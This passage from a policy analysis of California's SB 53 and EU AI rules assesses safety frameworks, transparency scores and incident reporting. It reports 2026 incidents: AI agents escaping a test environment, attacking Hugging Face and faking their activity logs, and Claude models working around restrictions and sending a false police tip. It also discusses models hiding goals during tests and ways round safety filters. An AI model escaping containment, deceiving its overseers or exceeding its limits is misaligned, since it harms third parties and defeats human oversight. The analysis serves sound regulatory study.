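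Regulators also can't wait for statistics on the catastrophes themselves. Suppose each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and that reporting cuts this chance by 13%, as it cut injuries in mines. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 86,000 developer-years with the rules and another 86,000 without them. With ten developers in each group, the study would take about 8,600 years. Regulators will have to judge the AI laws by earlier signs, such as whether a developer that finds a dangerous fault fixes it before release, and whether its rivals then check their own models for the same fault.

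## Do published safety documents change what AI developers do?

A published safety document has an effect if a developer tests, discloses or delays something because it had to write the document. Suppose Larkspur's framework commits the company to check each new model for signs that it could escape human control. If Larkspur had never run such a check and now hires two people to do it, the duty has changed what the company does. If staff instead copy old test results into a new document, the public may learn something, but nobody has tested the model more thoroughly.

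Outsiders can rarely tell what a company would have done without the law. There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release or adding a dangerous-capability test because of SB 53 or the EU's rules for AI models. But the laws have produced new documents, and some contain promises that the developers hadn't made before.

### New documents and new promises

Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, before laws required them. For these companies, the legal duty to have a framework changed little by itself.

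At least two of them then wrote a second document for regulators. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. OpenAI describes it as applying parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". In the document, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each.

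OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The laws therefore probably led OpenAI to make a new promise, though it has published little evidence that it has kept it.

It is harder to say whether the laws led any developer to publish its first framework. California has no list of the companies that SB 53 covers, and the main studies of frameworks follow the twelve developers that had already published one.

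The public can't see some of the new documents, such as the internal-use summaries that California receives. The EU's Code also asks for a description of internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what to include. A summary could lead a company to restrict a risky internal use, or it could be two vague paragraphs, and only the company and the regulator would know which.

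### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best baseline for judging the laws because it dates from the month before SB 53 took effect. It scores the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

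| Area | What the framework should cover | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and what measurements would show it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

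The gap is largest for governance, even though governance needs no scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint a senior risk officer immediately, but only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure written commitments. A company could do careful work that it never describes, or make many promises and ignore them. The criteria also reflect one view of good practice, which Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, had set out with others earlier that year. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it is twice as safe as a company that scores 17%.

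The wording of safety frameworks matters more now that SB 53 makes them enforceable. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a step can keep that promise without taking the step. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

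### What changes when companies revise their frameworks

A commitment in a company's safety framework is of little use if the company later drops it and nobody notices. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected every available public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer published to explain its changes.

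Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, counting as a commitment any statement that the company must, will or may do something. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result.

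Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about each material change. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced:** the explanation identifies the change and its direction, at least for a group of commitments.
- **Partly announced:** the explanation names the commitment or its group, but not how it changed.
- **Silent:** the explanation doesn't mention it at all.

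The strict rate is the share of material changes that were silent or only partly announced, and the lenient rate is the share that were silent. For example, when OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and was silent about 10, so the strict rate is 57% (24 / 42) and the lenient rate is 24% (10 / 42).

Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118). Zhu left out the other four revisions, all by Elon Musk's company xAI, which explained none of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

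| Revision | After SB 53 took effect? | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | No | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | No | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | No | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Yes | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Yes | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
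| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Yes | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | One of four | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation |

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them: the strict rate was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones.

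The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. With those included, 48% of all material changes weakened a framework. That is still a lot, but the companies are rewriting their promises, keeping some and replacing others, more than they are steadily abandoning them. A new commitment may also be less valuable than the one it replaced, and counting changes doesn't measure that.

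Some of the changes clearly matter. Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research by comparison with the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling of that pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and its list of twelve changes did not include this one.

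#### A language model did much of the coding

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the first round of labelling. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 labels individually, had the model repeat the whole task three times, and re-examined 249 rows where any of those runs disagreed. Most of the corrections reclassified changes from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate but does not change the strict rate.

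Two other Claude models then labelled a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about which ones the company had announced, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On the sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

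The 64% could therefore easily be a few points too high, but the models' disagreements don't change the general result. More seriously, no other person labelled the changes independently. Every model was also a version of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's own frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the data, so someone else could repeat the work with human readers.

The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. It fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. "Silent" refers only to whether the company explained a change. Both versions of a framework are often available, so a patient reader can find the changes by comparing them.

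#### Before and after SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to justify material changes, which could have improved their explanations in 2026. The rate on the strict standard was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. On the lenient standard, it rose from 23% to 35%.

That isn't evidence that the law made things worse, because eight revisions are very few and the companies differ between the two periods. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. SB 53 also requires a company to justify its revisions, but not to list the changes. A company can therefore comply by explaining why it made its framework more flexible, without saying which promises it removed.

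xAI's June 2026 revision is harder to reconcile with the law. It made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved commitments, and Zhu found no explanation of any kind. If xAI met the thresholds for a large frontier developer, it owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of a violation, and it may have published one somewhere that Zhu didn't look.

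### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, assesses what companies disclose about their models, rather than the promises that framework studies examine. It covers topics including training data, computing power, tests, safeguards and use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale.

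The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Among companies included in both of the last two editions, Meta fell by 29 points, Mistral by 37 and OpenAI by 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points.

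Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers changed many of the questions, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures willingness to fill in a long questionnaire. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

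The index provides little evidence about SB 53, which wasn't yet in force and doesn't require companies to disclose their training data or computing power. It is also a poor test of the EU's duties, which had applied for only about two months when the researchers finished scoring. Companies also send much of the European documentation to the AI Office, where the researchers can't score it. Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, but companies that were already fairly open may have been more willing to sign.

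#### Small and open developers

Size doesn't seem to determine how much a developer discloses. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had the top scores, averaging 78, though Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security teams ask difficult questions before agreeing to a contract. However, Cohere, a fairly small company that also sells to businesses, came last on frameworks. A small company can evidently publish a lot if its customers want it, but it may publish different things from those the frontier laws require.

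Open-weight developers scored above average as a group, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Anyone can download a model from Alibaba without learning what data went into it, and many smaller projects on Hugging Face also have incomplete documentation.

The index also found that most companies publish test results for their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests and check the results. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

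### Alleged violations

The two clearest complaints that a developer broke its own framework are both from the Midas Project and concern OpenAI. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such models to protect against them deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

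Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that reading but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, as it had explained in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release.

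Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", Fortune reported. The dispute shows how the law can be even weaker in practice, because outsiders have trouble proving a violation when a company writes an unclear rule and then interprets it on release day. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

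The September complaint is stronger because the wording at issue is plainer. After publishing its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that none of the three system cards gave the promised risk tiers or had sections matching the four risks. OpenAI had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control.

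OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices align with regulation. The company might have assigned the tiers privately, which would help with its promise to assess each model. But the law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessment in the transparency report. Unless OpenAI included an assessment of loss of control elsewhere, it is hard to see how it met both requirements.

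The maximum fines for three violations would total $3 million, less than the $3.8 million in sales that Larkspur would lose by delaying its new model for a week. A developer that cared only about money would therefore release the model on time and risk the fine, though a public court case could cost it more in lost customers and recruits.

### What regulators have done

There seems to be no public case of California imposing a penalty under SB 53. The state has taken OpenAI to court, but on other grounds. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53's reporting rules didn't cover the incident.

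California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

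The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance, on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations.

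If the state wins, published safety promises will matter more, including those that SB 53 doesn't require. A company that describes its precautions could have to show that it took them. The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines. But lawyers might then advise companies to promise less, and the ten topics that SB 53 requires companies to cover only partly limit how little they can promise.

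Four nonprofits have filed a broader lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems that they can't control. It relies heavily on the companies' own words, including interviews, a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's IPO filing, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

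Europe has fewer visible results so far. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model yet. It can ask for documents that the public never sees, so it may have privately pressed companies to make changes.

### Empty paperwork or weak enforcement?

Low scores and missing risk tiers fit two explanations. One is that companies write safety documents as a formality after making the real decisions. The other is that companies disclosed what suited them when disclosure was voluntary, and won't change until a regulator punishes somebody.

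The index supports the second explanation, at least for disclosure. Companies that make similar products scored from 14 to 95, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. If IBM can publish the information, most of its competitors probably can too. Stelling and colleagues' combined framework supports a similar conclusion, because each practice in it had already been adopted by at least one company.

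Better enforcement could therefore produce fuller documents, as it might have done for the clinical trials whose sponsors missed their deadlines without being fined. But it wouldn't necessarily make developers run more tests or hold back dangerous models. Anthropic's warning about insurance came in a document governed by securities law, which lets investors sue over misleading statements. The risk of being sued may have encouraged frankness, but companies selling shares also list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, without changing what they do.

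If California penalizes OpenAI over the missing risk tiers, the company's response would help show whether enforcement changes testing. If OpenAI builds an assessment for loss of control that it didn't have before, that would be strong evidence that an enforced duty can change testing. If it instead fills in the tiers using results it already had, enforcement would have improved little beyond the document. If it deletes the promise, the penalty would have made its framework weaker.

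Researchers could use future editions of the index to separate the law's effect from general trends by comparing items that SB 53 requires with items it doesn't. If summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments became fuller while disclosure of training data stayed poor, the law would be the likely reason. Researchers could make the same comparison in Europe, where providers must publish a summary of training content but need not publish their safety tests.

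Evidence about decisions is harder to get because it is in test plans, emails and the minutes of release meetings. An investigator would want to know when staff first proposed a test, whether they mentioned the law, and whether a bad result could have stopped the release. Attorneys general can subpoena these records, and whistleblowers may volunteer them. Illinois's compliance auditors don't have to assess whether the company would have acted differently without the law.

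So far, the clearest examples of outsiders changing a developer's safeguards come from testers who were given access to its systems, not from published documents. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around protective filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened the filters. Both companies had given the testers access voluntarily. OpenAI is now also rewriting its safety rules, but in response to a cyberattack by its own agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

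## Do incident reports and safety tests reveal dangers in time?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect, so the attack is a good test of whether incident reporting works. California officials concluded that the law didn't require a report. The public found out because both companies chose to describe what had happened.

An incident report is useful if other people can act on it before they have a similar incident, and a safety test is useful if it finds a danger before the model does harm. In 2026, tests found some dangers early, but several of the year's worst incidents happened during tests, and the reporting rules missed them.

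### From incident to warning

If one of Larkspur's models broke into another company's computers, five things would have to happen under California's law before a rival developer could learn from the official report.

1. Somebody at Larkspur has to notice. A company that monitors its models badly has less to report.
2. Larkspur has to decide that the break-in is a critical safety incident. Its own lawyers make that decision, and if they decide it isn't one, the state may never hear about it.
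3. Larkspur files a report with the Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The law doesn't ask for the cause or for what the company has changed since.
4. Officials have to read the report and understand why it matters.
5. Somebody has to warn other people. The office and the Attorney General may pass a report on, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Nothing in the law makes them warn other developers.

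Members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could have filed one about OpenAI. But the office is required to review only developers' reports, not the public's, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The fourth step depends on the office's staff, who usually handle wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment say California has yet to decide how to sort incident reports. One of their co-authors, Michael Chen, has since joined the office, so it has at least some specialist help.

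### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a way out and went looking for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and 700 joined the attack.

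Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it in mid-July. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. According to The Record, the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

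The two companies' later accounts differed greatly in detail. Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). One bullet point contained the important news that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services.

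OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their findings are valuable but can't show what OpenAI knew in May, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask.

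#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any such harm.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exception arguably didn't apply.

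OpenAI could answer that evading detection is part of hacking, or that stealing test answers doesn't show the increased catastrophic risk that the definition also requires. No court has considered either argument. Snow also gave the state's view before the two nonprofits published their findings in late August. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents required a report, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

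Europe's Code of Practice, which sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, may have covered the attack. There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI reported it to the AI Office.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened control of its computing systems and said this slowed research.

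In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The state moved more slowly. On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later he recommended wider incident reporting, which needs legislation. Four months after the attack, a developer in the same position would still have had no clearer duty to report.

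### Claude and the police tip

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed similar incidents at about the same time. The timing suggests that one company's announcement encouraged others to check their records or publish what they had found, as a good reporting system would.

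Anthropic made another disclosure on October 9, reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

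Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam. But the police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report about the tip. The tip injured nobody, and sending it wasn't an attempt to deceive Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may not be a frontier model, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train and Haiku 4.5 is older and small. OpenAI's proposed definition wouldn't have covered the tip either, because Claude didn't break through anyone's security or expose confidential information.

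A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the main problem was that nobody noticed. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its servers, but the police get false tips from many people and had no way to know that one came from an AI model. Only Anthropic could have connected the tip to the model.

### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Legislators deliberately left most near misses out of SB 53. Late in the session, they narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that, in the words of the committee's analysis, "actually result in harm".

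Near misses are useful mainly because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose models break out of their test environments 30 times a year across the industry, and one breakout in 300 injures somebody. The state would receive about one report every ten years if the law covered only breakouts that injure somebody, and 30 a year if it covered all of them. Each report could show how a model got out and why nobody stopped it sooner.

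The harm from a breakout can also depend on luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face because the test answers were likely to be there. If the answers had been on a hospital's servers, the same failure might have harmed patients, but OpenAI's engineers would have had the same weakness to fix.

The irregular activity in May is the best argument for a wider rule. If OpenAI had been required to report it within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters later connected OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A report might not have prevented the July attack, since the office can't order a developer to stop a test. But OpenAI would have had to investigate enough to write one, and a warning might have led other companies to check their own test environments.

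Requiring developers to report every incident would have drawbacks. Models fail in small ways all the time, and a few officials can't usefully read thousands of reports about blocked commands. A developer that expects punishment may also put less effort into looking for incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

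Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes. Pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties, and NASA publishes the reports without names. Removing names would hide the identity of frontier AI developers much less well, because there are far fewer of them than pilots.

Near-miss reports are most useful as descriptions of what went wrong. The number of near misses is a poor measure of safety because a developer with better monitoring will find more of them. A fall in minor incidents also doesn't prove that a catastrophe has become less likely, as the Deepwater Horizon's record showed.

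In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the police tip, because neither injured anybody. The bill's more important change would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of 2026.

### What California has received

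California hasn't published the number of incident reports it has received. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lets developers and the public submit reports confidentially but gives no totals. The agency's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027.

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She was speaking as head of the committee that oversees the law, and if she couldn't tell, outsiders are unlikely to be able to. If there are no incident reports, it could be because nothing reportable happened, because developers failed to notice incidents, or because they read the definition of an incident narrowly.

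There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A report may describe a weakness the developer hasn't fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies may also write more frankly if rivals and people suing them can't get a copy from the state.

These reasons don't justify hiding the number of reports, and they get weaker once a developer has fixed the problem. Hugging Face published 23 pages about an attack on its systems within weeks. The yearly summary must leave out names and combine the incidents, which will be difficult with so few companies. With only one report, almost any useful detail could identify the developer, so officials may leave most details out.

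### The dispute over whistleblowers

When a company misses an incident or keeps quiet about it, the state may have to rely on an employee to report it. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a failure to report an incident. It also protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

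The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls these rules a partial success. It praises the anonymous internal reporting channel that large frontier developers must have. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell its board every quarter about reports and its response to them.

The protection has several gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the session. The definition of a covered employee is vague. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee can also sue for damages.

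The 50-person threshold can also discourage employees from reporting dangers. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the irregular activity in May and wanted to tell the Attorney General. If the company hadn't broken any law, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was big enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Few people could be confident of that from some strange logs, so a cautious engineer might have stayed silent.

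Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* similarly complains that limits on who can report and what they can report may discourage employees with reasonable concerns. The Substack essay *More on SB 53* takes the opposite view, arguing that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers and that the new ones have serious side effects.

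The critics who want wider protection have the better case. California's older law protects employees who report violations, but the most worrying events of 2026 may not have been violations. Wider protection might lead a company that fears leaks to tell fewer of its staff about an incident. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that companies also have a reason to tell staff, because employees who know the company has already told the state have less reason to report the incident themselves.

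It is hard to find out why the rules became narrower. The San Francisco Public Press reported that opponents strongly objected to the early drafts. It requested legislative records that might show who had influenced the changes, but received only an archive of letters to other committees, and Senator Wiener couldn't recall the details.

### What a dangerous-capability test can show

Testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them. They give the model tasks that a real attacker would have to complete, often with its safeguards switched off, and measure how far it gets. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

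Tests can therefore show very well that a danger exists. In August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI clearly changed its plans because of a dangerous ability, although it was following its own framework and had just had a serious incident.

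Anthropic also tested the reassuring explanation that its July incidents happened because Claude thought it was in a simulation. Researchers altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

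Ruling out a danger is much harder, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that *n* test runs all go well is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model passes all 1,000 test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that customers run a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that the test resembles real use.

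A test result is even less informative if the model can recognize the test. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and their test would catch 60% of such models. After a clean result, the chance falls to 4.3% (0.04 / 0.94). But if most such models would recognize the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 5% of them, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 9.5%.

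### Do the laws ask for more than tests can prove?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that regulators rely on behavioural tests for claims that those tests can't support. The tests look only at what a model does, and a model that hides a harmful goal during a test can produce exactly the same results as a model without one. No amount of good behaviour can therefore prove that the goal is absent.

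They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. But they object to using the same tests to show that a model has no hidden objectives, won't deceive anyone and won't escape control.

Seth and Sankarapu looked at 21 laws, guidelines and other policies, and compared the access each seems to assume with the access outside testers usually get. Of the seven they discuss in detail, only SB 53 got their worst rating. They think its claims about catastrophic risk require evidence from inside the model, which independent testers rarely have the access to collect.

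One way to get such evidence is with a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in practice. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, a probe that caught 99 of them would also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

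Seth and Sankarapu don't think probes are ready to replace behavioural tests. They propose a voluntary trial in which outside testers combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence and publish the result even if the method fails. If it fails, they want lawmakers to stop asking for claims that nobody can check.

The best reply is that SB 53 requires a company only to report its assessments and their results, not to provide proof. A company can comply by reporting that it looked for signs of deception in certain tests and found none. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law even if no one can verify the underlying claim, so their title overstates what SB 53 requires.

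Regulators can also make sensible decisions without certainty by combining test results with monitoring, secure computers and limits on what a model can do. Aviation regulators similarly combine several imperfect kinds of evidence about an aircraft. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand aircraft failures much better than AI model failures.

Limiting what a model can do might work even if the model has a harmful goal. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that those limits can fail even in a test environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated, so developers have to test the containment as well as the model.

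Seth and Sankarapu are right about the narrower point that no developer can currently support the claim "The model has no hidden goals" with tests alone. The statement "We found no evidence of hidden goals" in a system card can be an honest summary of good tests, but it does not establish that the model has none.

### What can small developers find?

A small developer that hosts its own model can keep logs, look for unusual activity, answer complaints and run public tests on an ordinary computer cluster. The 30-person lab in Lyon, for example, could check whether its model answers common requests for dangerous information. But it would struggle to hire biologists and security experts to judge whether the answers would help an attacker, or to follow hundreds of agents through a test that lasts days.

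Requiring every small lab to test its models for hacking could create new dangers. Such a test needs a secure environment, and OpenAI's environment failed despite the company's resources. OpenAI has said that its new protections caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A startup running the same test with fewer engineers might be more likely to let a model escape than to learn something useful. Having a specialist run the test would often be safer.

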